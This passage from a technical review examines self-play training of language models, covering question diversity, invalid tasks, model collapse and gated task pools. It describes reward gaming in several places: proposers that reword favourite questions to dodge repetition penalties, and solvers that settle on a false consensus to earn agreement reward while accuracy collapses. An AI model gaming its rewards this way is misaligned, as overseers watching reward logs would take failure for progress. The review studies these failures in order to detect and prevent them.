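At 4B, the full method finished 18.1 points above the baseline, but the gap was already 16.9 points in the first iteration. The paper says the baseline plateaued after iteration 2 or 3. That fits the 8B model, but at 4B the baseline's score grew almost as much as the full method's. The dropout mask therefore raised diversity mostly in the first iteration, and only the 8B runs give clear evidence that it also prevented stagnation.

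Most of the immediate increase came from masking part of the vocabulary while the proposer wrote its questions. This variety depends on how the program samples from the proposer and would disappear without the mask. The training-only version is better evidence that the proposer changed, because there it wrote its questions with the full vocabulary. That version finished 3.6 points above the baseline at 4B and 3.9 at 8B, a much smaller gain than in the headline comparison.

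Ill-posed questions do not fully explain the added variety. On well-posed questions alone, dropout still had a higher Vendi score than the baseline, by 11.4 at 4B and 7.5 at 8B. On questions with correct answers, the advantage shrank to 7.1 and 2.8. The 4B difference is more convincing because the two sets were nearly the same size (269 and 275 questions), so sample size cannot account for it. However, dropout lowered the share of admitted questions that were well-posed to 76% at 4B and 79% at 8B, compared with 90% and 91% in the baselines.

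### Solver accuracy and the test on fresh models

The average accuracy of the solvers on six mathematics benchmarks after five iterations was:

| Proposer setting | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Full vocabulary (baseline) | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| Dropout, α = 0.85 | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Dropout, α = 0.75 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| α = 0.75, training only | 37.4 | 41.8 |
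| α = 0.75, writing only | 37.8 | 42.2 |

At 8B, the stronger mask improved on the baseline by 4.4 points. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 1.7 points for this difference, if the errors on the six benchmarks are independent. This is fairly good evidence of a real gain, although three runs per setting give only rough standard errors. More than four-fifths of the gain came from three small benchmarks: an AMC set of 40 competition problems and two AIME sets of 30 each.

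KL-Cov and Clip-Cov gained about two points at 8B parameters, while general features of the questions, such as length and variety of numbers, stayed within 2% of the baseline. Some of the improvement may therefore not require visibly different tasks.

Within the self-play loop, the effect of better questions is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in training. Dineen and colleagues therefore trained a fresh 4B model on each of the final question sets from four 8B runs. They first had GPT-5-mini solve every question and kept only those where its answer matched the proposer's, which left between 20% and 31% of each set. Without this training, the 4B model averaged 30.1 on seven benchmarks. It averaged 41.3 after training on the dropout questions, 39.4 on the KL-Cov questions, 38.2 on the baseline questions and 37.5 on the Clip-Cov questions.

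Because the labels no longer came from the solver's own judgments, the result supports the claim that the dropout questions were better training material. But the size of the advantage is uncertain. The AMC score was 50.0 with the dropout questions and 40.0 with the baseline questions. This difference of four problems accounts for almost half of the gap in the average. All scores on the small benchmarks correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests one training run per question set. The verified sets may also have differed in size, and training went through each one three times, so one model may have had more training than another.

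### Repetition in R-Zero and R-Diverse

In the R-Diverse study, Li and colleagues tracked R-Zero's repetition penalty and used their skill-aware embeddings to measure the actual repetition among its questions. The penalty fell over the iterations, while repetition rose both within each iteration and between iterations.

A penalty can fall in this way if the proposer learns to reword its favorite questions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on R-Zero, give a direct example in *Questioning the Questions*. They had GPT-5.6-Sol group 200 admitted questions from R-Zero's fifth iteration by mathematical structure. The three largest groups made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero's BLEU comparison, which determines the penalty, split the largest group into 22 clusters. If a type of question makes up 22% of a batch, each question of that type has a penalty of 0.22 when BLEU puts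 them all in one cluster, but only 0.01 when it splits them into 22 equal clusters.

In GPT-4o's duplicate checks, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. The rise in R-Zero is hard to interpret by itself because duplicates become more likely as the memory bank grows. But R-Diverse's bank also grew and its duplicate share still fell, so the contrast between the two runs is stronger evidence than either trend alone.

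The comparison may still have missed some duplicates, because GPT-4o received only the three earlier questions with the nearest embeddings. R-Diverse trains its proposer to move away from old questions in those same embeddings, so some true duplicates may not have been among the three. A search with an independent encoder would show how often this happened. Policy entropy, which does not depend on the embeddings, rose from 0.64 to 0.94 in R-Diverse and stayed low in R-Zero. This suggests that R-Diverse's proposer kept exploring, but more varied wording can also raise entropy.

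R-Diverse's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose in every iteration:

| Model | Base | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.98 | 50.07 | 50.68 | 51.63 | 52.59 |
| 8B | 49.18 | 54.18 | 54.70 | 55.40 | 55.95 | 56.46 |

R-Zero's 4B solver reached 49.1 in the third iteration and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the base model's score. The 8B solver declined much less, from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1.

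The steady rise at 4B depends heavily on one benchmark, AIME 2025, where the score rose from 2.19 in iteration 2 to 6.25 in iteration 3 and 16.04 in iteration 4. The average of the other six benchmarks fell slightly between iterations 3 and 4, from 58.1 to 57.6, before rising to 59.5. The contrast with R-Zero at 4B is far too large to come from AIME 2025 alone, but the smaller steps between iterations are less certain.

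The same caution applies to the ablations, in which Li and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 4B version:

| Version | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.59 | – |
| No memory bank | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| No memory penalties, replay kept | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| No penalty for the closest match | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| No penalty for average similarity | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| No replay of old questions | 51.18 | −1.41 |
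| No skill-aware measurement | 50.50 | −2.09 |
| Embeddings of the question instead of its code | 50.79 | −1.80 |

Removing any component lowered the score, as expected if each one helped. But the AIME 2025 score changed enough between iterations 2 and 4 to move the seven-benchmark average by two points, about as much as most of the removals did. The evidence is strongest for the memory bank as a whole and too weak to rank the individual components. Replay also contributed, so some of the memory bank's benefit may come from preventing forgetting instead of increasing variety.

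### Prism and the coverage of mathematical topics

A proposer may avoid exact repeats but still cover very few topics. Mishra measured coverage with Prism's 128 fixed cells. The base model's questions occupied 89 cells, R-Zero's 65 and Prism's 107. The published entropies correspond to about 31, 13 and 56 effective cells, respectively.

In R-Zero, one cell contained 951 questions, almost two-fifths of the total and nearly 50 times the average per cell. Most asked for the smallest n for which one polynomial divides another, with small changes to the polynomials. R-Zero's reward did not depend on these cells, so the comparison with the base model is good evidence of narrowing. Prism's coverage is weaker evidence because it was part of the reward. Mishra compared only overall distributions, so the results do not show in which iteration R-Zero narrowed.

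The accuracy results are less clear. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the coverage reward alone raised the score from 79.60 to 80.46. Starting each new proposer from the latest solver, without the coverage reward, lowered it to 79.12, and using both gave 81.02. A score near 80% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

Mishra describes the baseline as R-Zero re-implemented under the same conditions as Prism, but five of the baseline's seven benchmark scores match R-Zero's scores in the R-Diverse paper to two decimal places. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so these scores may come from earlier published results. In that case, differences in hardware, training settings or evaluation could explain part of Prism's advantage.

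### A comparison under shared settings

Each of these methods beat R-Zero in the paper that introduced it. Li, Huang and colleagues ran several of them with shared settings, including *OCNR* (Lee and colleagues, 2026), which rewards novelty differently. It trains a detector on the solver's internal representations of problems the solver has already practiced, and lowers the proposer's reward when the detector classifies a new problem as familiar. Lee and colleagues report that this prevents the usual decline and lets models improve for many more iterations.

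The comparison covered five iterations with Qwen3-4B and OctoThinker-3B, a model from the Llama family. The table gives the best average that each method reached on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero on the 4B model shrank from 3.5 points in its own paper to 0.7 here. OCNR was slightly better than R-Zero on one model and slightly worse on the other. The researchers were testing their own method, R-Quest, and may not have tuned the other methods as well. R-Diverse and OCNR also aim mainly to prevent the decline after the peak, which best scores don't measure. The results still suggest that greater novelty adds little to R-Zero's best score.

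R-Quest checks questions for both validity and novelty. Before self-play, the solver is trained on examples labeled by GPT-5.6-Sol so that it answers "INVALID" when a question is flawed. During self-play, a frozen copy of the base model compares each new question with eight others from the batch, and the proposer earns no difficulty reward if any is of the same type. Over ten iterations on the 4B model, R-Zero fell to 34.6, well below the base model, while R-Quest ended at 51.9. R-Quest's advantage does not come from self-play alone, because it starts with labels from a much stronger model.

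### Invalid questions as a separate cause

The validity check detects invalid questions, which can go unnoticed in diversity measures or even raise their scores. Li, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of five R-Zero iterations and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Among the fifth-iteration questions that passed the gate, only 27.6% were valid. The gate thus lowered the share of valid questions in the training set, probably because ambiguous questions can look moderately difficult.

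Invalid questions became more common as R-Zero's performance declined, but this doesn't show that they caused the decline. To test their effect, an experiment compared two training sets of 1,273 questions that shared the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second set, changing their topic and difficulty as little as possible. Training on the original set raised the average score only slightly, from the base model's 46.17 to 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91.

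This is one of the cleaner interventions because the two sets were the same size and had mostly the same content. A strong model may improve a question in other ways while repairing it, so validity may not explain the whole difference. Still, the experiment suggests that restoring diversity alone would not have prevented R-Zero's decline. This is consistent with *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which concluded that a strict data filter prevented collapse under every reward it tested.

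### Why the studies disagree about novelty

Dineen and colleagues found a flat novelty rate in their R-Zero baseline, while Li and colleagues found that R-Zero recycled more and more of its earlier questions. The main measurements of R-Zero's tasks are:

| Study | Measure | Result in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Dineen and colleagues | Novelty rate, text embeddings | Flat over five iterations |
| Dineen and colleagues | Cumulative Vendi score | 44.6 to 52.1 (4B), 40.0 to 42.2 (8B) |
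| Li and colleagues | Similarity to past questions, code embeddings | Rising |
| Li and colleagues | Duplicates according to GPT-4o | 71% to 84% |
| Mishra | Occupied cells out of 128 | 65, against 89 for the base model |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | Share of the three largest question types | 59.5% in iteration 5 |

The encoder may explain some of this difference. Dineen and colleagues embedded the text of each question, so a reworded question could look new, while Li and colleagues embedded the solution code. But the encoder is unlikely to explain all of it. In Dineen and colleagues' baseline, the Vendi score changed between iterations 1 and 2 while the novelty rate did not, although both used the same embeddings. Mishra also detected R-Zero's narrowing with a text encoder.

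The threshold probably matters more. A question counts as new only if its nearest earlier question is more than 0.3 away, so the novelty rate stays at zero if this distance shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 for every question. Li and colleagues use no threshold. For each question, they average its highest and mean similarity to the memory bank. In this example, their measure would rise by 0.05 even if the mean similarity stayed the same.

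The growing history should have lowered the novelty rate, so a flat rate is stranger and less reassuring than it looks. Something must have offset this effect in the baseline. The move towards easier questions after the first iteration could have done so for a while, as could garbled questions, which resemble nothing in the history.

The studies may also have measured different kinds of proposers. By the end, Dineen and colleagues' baseline mostly wrote easy word problems. Li and colleagues' examples from R-Zero go in the opposite direction. An early number theory problem was to find a number whose square has twice as many divisors as the number itself. By iteration 5, the proposer was inventing "super-divisible" numbers, which it defined using remainders of Euler's totient function.

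Judgments of question quality differ as much. In the last iteration, GPT-4.1-mini rated about 90% of the admitted questions in Dineen and colleagues' baselines as well-posed, while GPT-5.6-Sol rated only 27.6% as valid in the run by Li, Huang and colleagues. A stronger judge may notice more flaws, and simple questions about cookies are easier to pose correctly than questions about newly invented kinds of number.

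The proposers could differ because of their training settings. Dineen and colleagues used batches of 16 for the proposer, compared with 128 in R-Diverse, which gives a repetition penalty fewer questions to compare. Their loop also gave no difficulty reward outside the middle range of agreement and used the proposer's answers as labels. Calculating both novelty measures on both sets of questions would require no further training and would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement and how much from the runs.

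Epiplexity is also hard to compare across studies. It settled after one iteration in Dineen and colleagues' baseline, but jumped between widely separated levels in the coding tasks that Liu, Qi and colleagues studied. In those coding tasks, the proposer's and solver's rewards rose together, so neither would have revealed the jumps. Dineen and colleagues reported bits per token, trained only a small set of added weights in the observing model, and used held-out questions to decide when to stop training. Liu, Qi and colleagues reported total bits. The two sets of estimates can't be put on one scale, and their different patterns don't show that one kind of self-play is more stable.

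### When more diversity did not help

At 4B, vocabulary dropout with α at 0.75 raised the final cumulative Vendi score by 35%, but the solver averaged 36.5, compared with 38.3 for the baseline. With a weaker mask, at 0.85, the solver averaged 39.3. Dineen and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity, since a smaller model has fewer other ways to express a question when words are missing. The published standard errors give an uncertainty of about 1.2 points for the 1.8-point drop, so the stronger mask may have had no real effect on accuracy, but there is no sign of a benefit in proportion to the extra diversity.

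The number of usable questions may also explain why the results differed at 4B and 8B. In the last iteration, dropout roughly doubled the number of admitted questions with correct answers at 8B, from 163 to 325, but barely changed it at 4B, from 275 to 269. Diversity rose at both sizes, but accuracy rose with the stronger mask only at 8B, where the number of questions with correct answers also rose. Training on equal numbers of these questions from each run would separate the effect of diversity from the effect of quantity.

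Prism's results also suggest that the pressure towards diversity can be too strong. The weight λ on its coverage reward was normally 5, which gave a MATH-500 score of 81.02. Raising it to 8 lowered the score to 78.80, and Mishra suggests that the proposer began to favour rare topics over good questions. A weight of 1 gave an even lower score, 78.32. The best weight may therefore be near 5, but the evidence is weak because the benchmark has only 500 problems.

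Dineen and colleagues found another possible limit of dropout when they paired an 8B proposer with a 4B solver. Without dropout, the solver averaged 38.8, about the same as with a 4B proposer. Applying dropout while the 8B model wrote questions lowered the average to 37.4. The combined standard error is about 1.6 points, so this drop is even less certain than the one with the stronger mask. In a separate test with a small instruction-tuned model, self-play did not improve on the starting model with or without dropout, so there was no gain for diversity to increase.

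Dineen and colleagues attribute the poor result from pairing models of different sizes to the live adjustment of difficulty, which they think works badly when the proposer is much more capable than the solver. They note that questions from an 8B run had trained a fresh 4B model well, so the content of such questions can suit a smaller solver. But for that test they had removed every question whose answer GPT-5-mini could not confirm, and the live loop had no such check. Wrong answers could therefore explain the poor result just as well as badly adjusted difficulty. Repeating the live pairing with verified answers would help to decide between the two explanations.

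## Controlled experiments on collapse

In the R-Zero runs, variety, validity and label accuracy all changed over the same few iterations, so it is hard to tell which change caused the damage. Simpler experiments vary one thing at a time. Most study model collapse, the loss of diversity and quality in models trained repeatedly on data that earlier models generated. The simplest case has no language model or reward and shows how far a task set can narrow by chance.

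### Narrowing by chance

Take a bell curve as the "model". In each generation, draw n numbers from the curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k generations,

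expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, about 60% of the variance remains after 50 generations.

Most runs lose more variance than this average. About half keep less than 36% of their variance, while one in ten gains at least 30%, which pulls the average up. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) studies a version that divides by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in each run still eventually shrinks to zero. This happens because every generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a gain and a loss of the same percentage leave it smaller than before.

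Averages over many runs can therefore mislead. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove for a similar case, in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, that the expected squared error of the variance grows without limit, although the variance itself shrinks to zero in almost every run. The error grows because a few runs have enormous variance. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that what happens in almost every run is more informative than the expected value, and this seems right for anyone monitoring a single training run.

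Collapse is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues find that the spread takes roughly n generations to disappear, where n is how many numbers are drawn per generation. With 8,000 numbers per generation, the expected loss of spread after 50 generations is 0.6%.

Rare topics can disappear much sooner. If 1% of a proposer's tasks concern a certain topic, a sample of 100 tasks contains none of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the next proposer copies the proportions in that sample, the topic can't return. The probability that it has vanished rises to about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Suresh and colleagues prove that a topic with λ tasks in the first set survives k rounds with a probability of at least

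1 − exp(−λ/k)

so survival depends mainly on the number of tasks, not on the topic's share. With 2,000 tasks per round, the same 1% topic starts with 20 tasks, and the chance of losing it within five rounds is about 0.2%.

If the process runs long enough without intervention, only one topic remains. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that each topic's chance of being the last one equals its original share. A proposer that starts with 40% algebra and 10% probability questions would end up with only algebra in 40% of runs and only probability questions in 10%. None of these outcomes would be evidence of a preference for the surviving topic.

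Chance alone is the null case for a shrinking task set. The alternative is that the reward, the gate or the proposer systematically favors some tasks, which is selection. Evidence for selection must show that the set narrowed faster, or in a more consistent direction, than chance would explain. Selection tends to remove the same topics in each run, while the topics lost by chance vary. A few matching runs are still weak evidence, because three independent runs with the four-topic mix would all end on the same topic 10% of the time by chance alone.

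### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original distribution and usually varies much less. They name three causes: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. The bell-curve example involves only finite samples.

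The main experiment used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, and Wikipedia text. Training on the real text lowered the model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. For each 64-token stretch of the real text, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, and these continuations became the training data for the next generation. Perplexity on real text rose over the generations, although the models still learned part of the task. In a second setting, where each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. That setting used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.

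Over successive generations, the share of text to which the first model assigned high probability grew, and so did the share that it would almost never have generated. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colors. A diversity score could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether the repetition or the errors had the larger effect. Penalizing repetition roughly doubled the perplexity and left the models at least as prone to collapse.

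Besides chance, the decoding method contributed to the collapse here. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out rare wording even when the model has learned it well. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with random sampling. Errors grew faster at a temperature of 0.3, which favors probable words, than at 1.0. A proposer's sampling settings can therefore add selection to a loop that otherwise has none.

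### Replacing data and accumulating it

In Shumailov and colleagues' first setting, each generation's text replaces the previous data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with accumulation, which adds each generation's text to the original data and all earlier generated text. They trained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, starting each generation from an untrained model. The error on held-out text rose in every configuration with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation.

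An accumulated dataset is also larger, which could explain the benefit. The researchers therefore grew a purely synthetic dataset to the same size at each step. Performance still declined, but more slowly.

Estimating the mean of a bell curve shows why the three methods differ. With replacement, each new estimate equals the previous one plus a sampling error of variance 1/n, for a curve with variance 1. These errors add up like the steps of a random walk. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i, so its error shifts the estimate by 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much variance. The table gives the resulting error variance as a multiple of 1/n, the error of a single estimate from real data:

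| Data used in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only, fixed size | 10 | 50 | None |
| Newest synthetic data only, growing by n each time | 2.9 | 4.5 | None |
| All data so far, including the real data | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if each generation trains only on new synthetic data, the sample has to grow faster than linearly to prevent collapse. Biased estimates require even faster growth. Doubling the sample each generation would keep the error in this example below 2/n, but the sample would soon become impractically large.

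Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With replacement, the models came to produce nearly the same face every time. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared, and the error still rose slowly. They note that another group, using a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset, saw rapid decline despite accumulation.

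Whether the face models collapsed depends on the definition. *Position* (2025) counts at least eight, some based on total error and others on variance or the loss of rare cases. It also points out that when data accumulate, the share of real data falls towards zero, but the error probably remains limited. A task set can therefore keep a stable average score while losing its rarest topics.

Self-play loops use both methods. R-Zero trains on new questions in each iteration, while R-Diverse replays some old ones and Absolute Zero keeps a buffer. The analogy to the collapse experiments is incomplete because none of these loops starts each iteration from an untrained model, so the proposer's weights can preserve a topic that is missing from one batch.

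### Larger models and groups of models

The early experiments used very small models, so it was unclear whether larger ones would also decline. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It generated each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

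| Start of each text | 7B, average score | 7B, perplexity | 13B, average score | 13B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| Nothing, after round 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 3 real tokens, after round 3 | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 64 real tokens, after round 3 | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

All six runs ended below their starting average across six benchmarks, but by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. Filtering the 7B model's text by perplexity produced no gain.

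Both models scored higher after training on a billion tokens of real text than after one round on generated text (60.6 versus 59.7 for the 7B model, and 65.3 versus 64.5 for the 13B model). The real text came from the higher-quality collection intended for the second stage of OLMo-2's pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human authorship. In a second control, which used the original first-stage collection, the 13B model scored 65.1, close to its starting level. The 7B model's reported score of 66.3 is hard to believe, because one reading benchmark jumped by 19 points and the perplexity matches the other control's to three decimal places.

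Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether falling diversity explained the decline, but found no consistent relationship between mean pairwise distance and benchmark scores. That measure is insensitive to many kinds of narrowing, so the result doesn't rule out a loss of diversity. GPT-4o's judgments of quality changed much more. When the 7B model started from nothing, GPT-4o preferred the model's text to real text in 10.8% of comparisons in the first round and 1.4% in the third.

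Using several models may slow the decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten iterations, they pooled and shuffled the models' output and split it equally among the models again. A single model had the best average perplexity over the first two or three iterations, depending on the model family. Over all ten, groups of four did best. The groups of 16 started badly because each model had little data, but they improved later.

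With a larger, 350-million-parameter model, the best group size over ten iterations rose from 4 to 16, mainly because single models collapsed more severely. Mixing in 10% real data improved the results but barely changed the best group size. Dividing the data also leaves less for each model, which can itself help once the data are poor. In further tests by Hodel and West, neither this reduction in data nor overfitting fully explained the effect. They suggest that a model learns more from another model's output than from its own.

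The best group size thus depended on how many iterations were counted. Many self-play studies stop after five iterations, so a method that looks best in them may not remain the best over more iterations.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for mixed results like these. It analyzes models that learn from each other and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from stable sources, but that collapse occurs when unstable sources contaminate the training data. Self-play also raises the question of what enters the training set.

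### From text to tasks

Tasks in reinforcement learning collapse differently from text. A text model is trained to reproduce its data, so anything missing from the sample tends to become less likely. A proposer trained with GRPO shifts toward tasks that earn more reward than its others. This selection is part of the method, and it can change the mix of tasks much faster than chance omissions from a sample would.

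Collapse also has to be judged by a different standard when a model generates tasks instead of text. For text, the original distribution is the target, and any lasting departure from it is a loss. A proposer has no such target and is supposed to stop writing questions that the solver has mastered, so losing some topics is desirable. Collapse in this setting means that the loop no longer improves the solver, or makes it worse.

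Finally, an outside check can raise accuracy by adding information the model lacked, but the model's solutions may still become less varied. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own answers to fixed sets of questions, using known solutions to tell right answers from wrong ones. First-attempt accuracy generally rose over the first four or five iterations. With one method, Llama-2-7B gained 12.3 points on the GSM8K word problems. Over the same period, the solutions became less varied and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem fell. Comparing task sets could not have detected either decline, because the questions stayed the same.

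### Seven configurations with and without a gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the gate's effect from the reward's. They used a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both proposer and solver, in a loop similar to Absolute Zero's. The proposer writes a Python function with an input, and the solver predicts the printed output.

The gate admits a task to the training pool only if the task's program runs and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, every response that the software can parse enters the pool. The solver's reward is based on either correctness or agreement. The correctness reward compares each answer with the program's real output. The agreement reward is the share of the solver's 16 attempts that give the same answer, so an answer that appears 12 times earns 0.75 whether or not it is correct.

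The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight attempts. The solver's answers can be graded against either the program's real output or the output the proposer claims. If they are graded against the claimed output and the claim is wrong, a correct answer counts as wrong and the proposer's reward goes up.

Python has complications that could cause collapse by themselves. The model has seen a great deal of it in pretraining, and some programs have more than one acceptable output. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in an invented language with 15 operators, two integer variables and always a single integer as output. The results were:

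| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Correctness | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Correctness | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Correctness | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
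| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the invented language. With the gate on, all three Python runs learned, and the agreement reward did almost as well as the correctness reward. Scores fell to nearly zero in all four runs with the gate off. Results followed the same pattern on two other tests, finding a program's input and writing code.

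On the invented language, only the two runs with an agreement reward collapsed when the gate was off. The two with a correctness reward stayed near their starting level. The test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gains with the gate on are less certain. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the gate. For the invented language, this is true only in the sense that the runs without the gate did not clearly improve.

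With an agreement reward, the solver can earn full reward by giving the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. Once all 16 attempts match, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues found that after the solver had settled on a false consensus, invalid tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones, because agreement was easiest to reach on them.

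The correctness reward failed on Python for another reason. Without a gate, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed or side effects, so the reward carried little information. That explains why the solver stopped learning, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.002, because a purely noisy reward should not push accuracy to zero so reliably. The solver may have learned a habit that earned rewards on broken programs and ruined its answers on working ones. Samples of its answers would help test this.

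Pu and colleagues also describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". With an agreement reward and no gate, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the real output than when it used the proposer's own claim. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, which lead the solver to a false consensus more quickly. The evidence is weak because the paper gives one result per configuration and both runs ended near zero. On the invented language, moreover, the run that used the real output ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

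The pool in these experiments held up to 16,384 tasks, and the solver trained on a mixture of recent and older ones. This resembles accumulation but did not prevent collapse. Keeping old data limits sampling error, but if invalid tasks keep entering the pool, it preserves them too.

The gate needs a way to check validity, and for Python it can run the program. For optimization problems, Jiang and colleagues include a comparable check in their proposer's reward, a strict test of whether standard software can read the problem and solve it to an optimum. Competition mathematics has no equally simple test, so R-Zero's gate relies on agreement.

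### Letting some invalid tasks through

A gate in practice is rarely perfect. Pu and colleagues therefore let each Python program that failed the check into the pool with probability ε, the leak rate. They used the configuration with the least outside information, in which the proposer's reward depends on its own claims and the solver's on agreement. For each leak rate they recorded three averages from late in training: the accuracy at predicting program output, a mixed average that includes other kinds of problem, and the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its actual accuracy on the training tasks. They state these values in the text:

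| Leak rate | Agreement–correctness gap | Accuracy at predicting output | Mixed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.674 | 0.619 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.668 | – |
| 20% | – | 0.651 | – |
| 40% | – | 0.004 | 0.329 |
| 70% | – | – | 0.305 |

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap nearly tripled while accuracy hardly changed. Between 20% and 40%, accuracy at predicting output fell to almost zero. The mixed average was still slightly above its starting level of 0.313 at 40%, and fell below it only at 70%.

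These percentages don't transfer directly to other loops, because the share of invalid tasks in training depends on how many proposed programs fail the check as well as on the leak rate. If half fail, a 5% leak makes about 5% of the admitted tasks invalid. If nine in ten fail, the same leak makes about 31% invalid. The share of admitted tasks that are invalid would be a better figure for comparing systems.

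Research suggests that training on fixed task sets tolerates more verifier errors. Pu and colleagues cite one study in which training with up to 15% wrong verdicts achieved most of the benefit of a clean verifier, and a proof that learning becomes harmful only when the verifier is worse than chance. They attribute the earlier collapse in their own loop to feedback, in which invalid tasks change the proposer and it then writes more of them. But the solver's reward in the leak experiment used no verifier, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of the agreement reward.

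A further run suggests that small leaks may do more damage than the table shows. Its gate was strict for the first 150 steps and then had a 5% leak. Until step 400, the run matched one with a strict gate throughout. Its accuracy was then much lower, at 0.420 compared with 0.674 by step 450 and 0.481 compared with 0.686 at step 500. This is odd, because a 5% leak from the start had done very little damage. Variation between runs could explain the difference, or the damage from a small leak may appear only after a delay. Repeating both leaky runs for longer would help to decide between these explanations.

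### Which measures warned and which misled

The agreement–correctness gap was the most sensitive measure in the leak experiment, since it responded at the lowest leak rate. This doesn't prove that it gives the earliest warning during a run, because the experiment compared averages from late in training at different leak rates, and an early warning must appear before accuracy falls in the same run. In the Python runs with an agreement reward and no gate, the gap approached its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, which leaves little time to react.

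The gap should also be compared with that of a healthy run, because it was already 0.16 with a strict gate. Computing it requires correct answers, which are easy to get from working programs but harder to get in mathematics. For mathematics, a stronger model can label a sample of questions, as in the checks of R-Zero's majority votes.

The agreement reward was misleading because it rises as a solver's answers converge on the same wrong answer. The collapsing runs would have looked like rapid progress to anyone who checked only the reward logs.

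Accuracy on the practiced kind of problem fell next, between leak rates of 20% and 40%. The mixed average held up longer only relative to its starting level. The strict-gate run had nearly doubled that level, to 0.619, so a mixed average of 0.329 meant almost all of the improvement was missing. Comparing the run with a clean control would have revealed the collapse at a leak rate of 40%, as would reporting each benchmark separately if there were no control.

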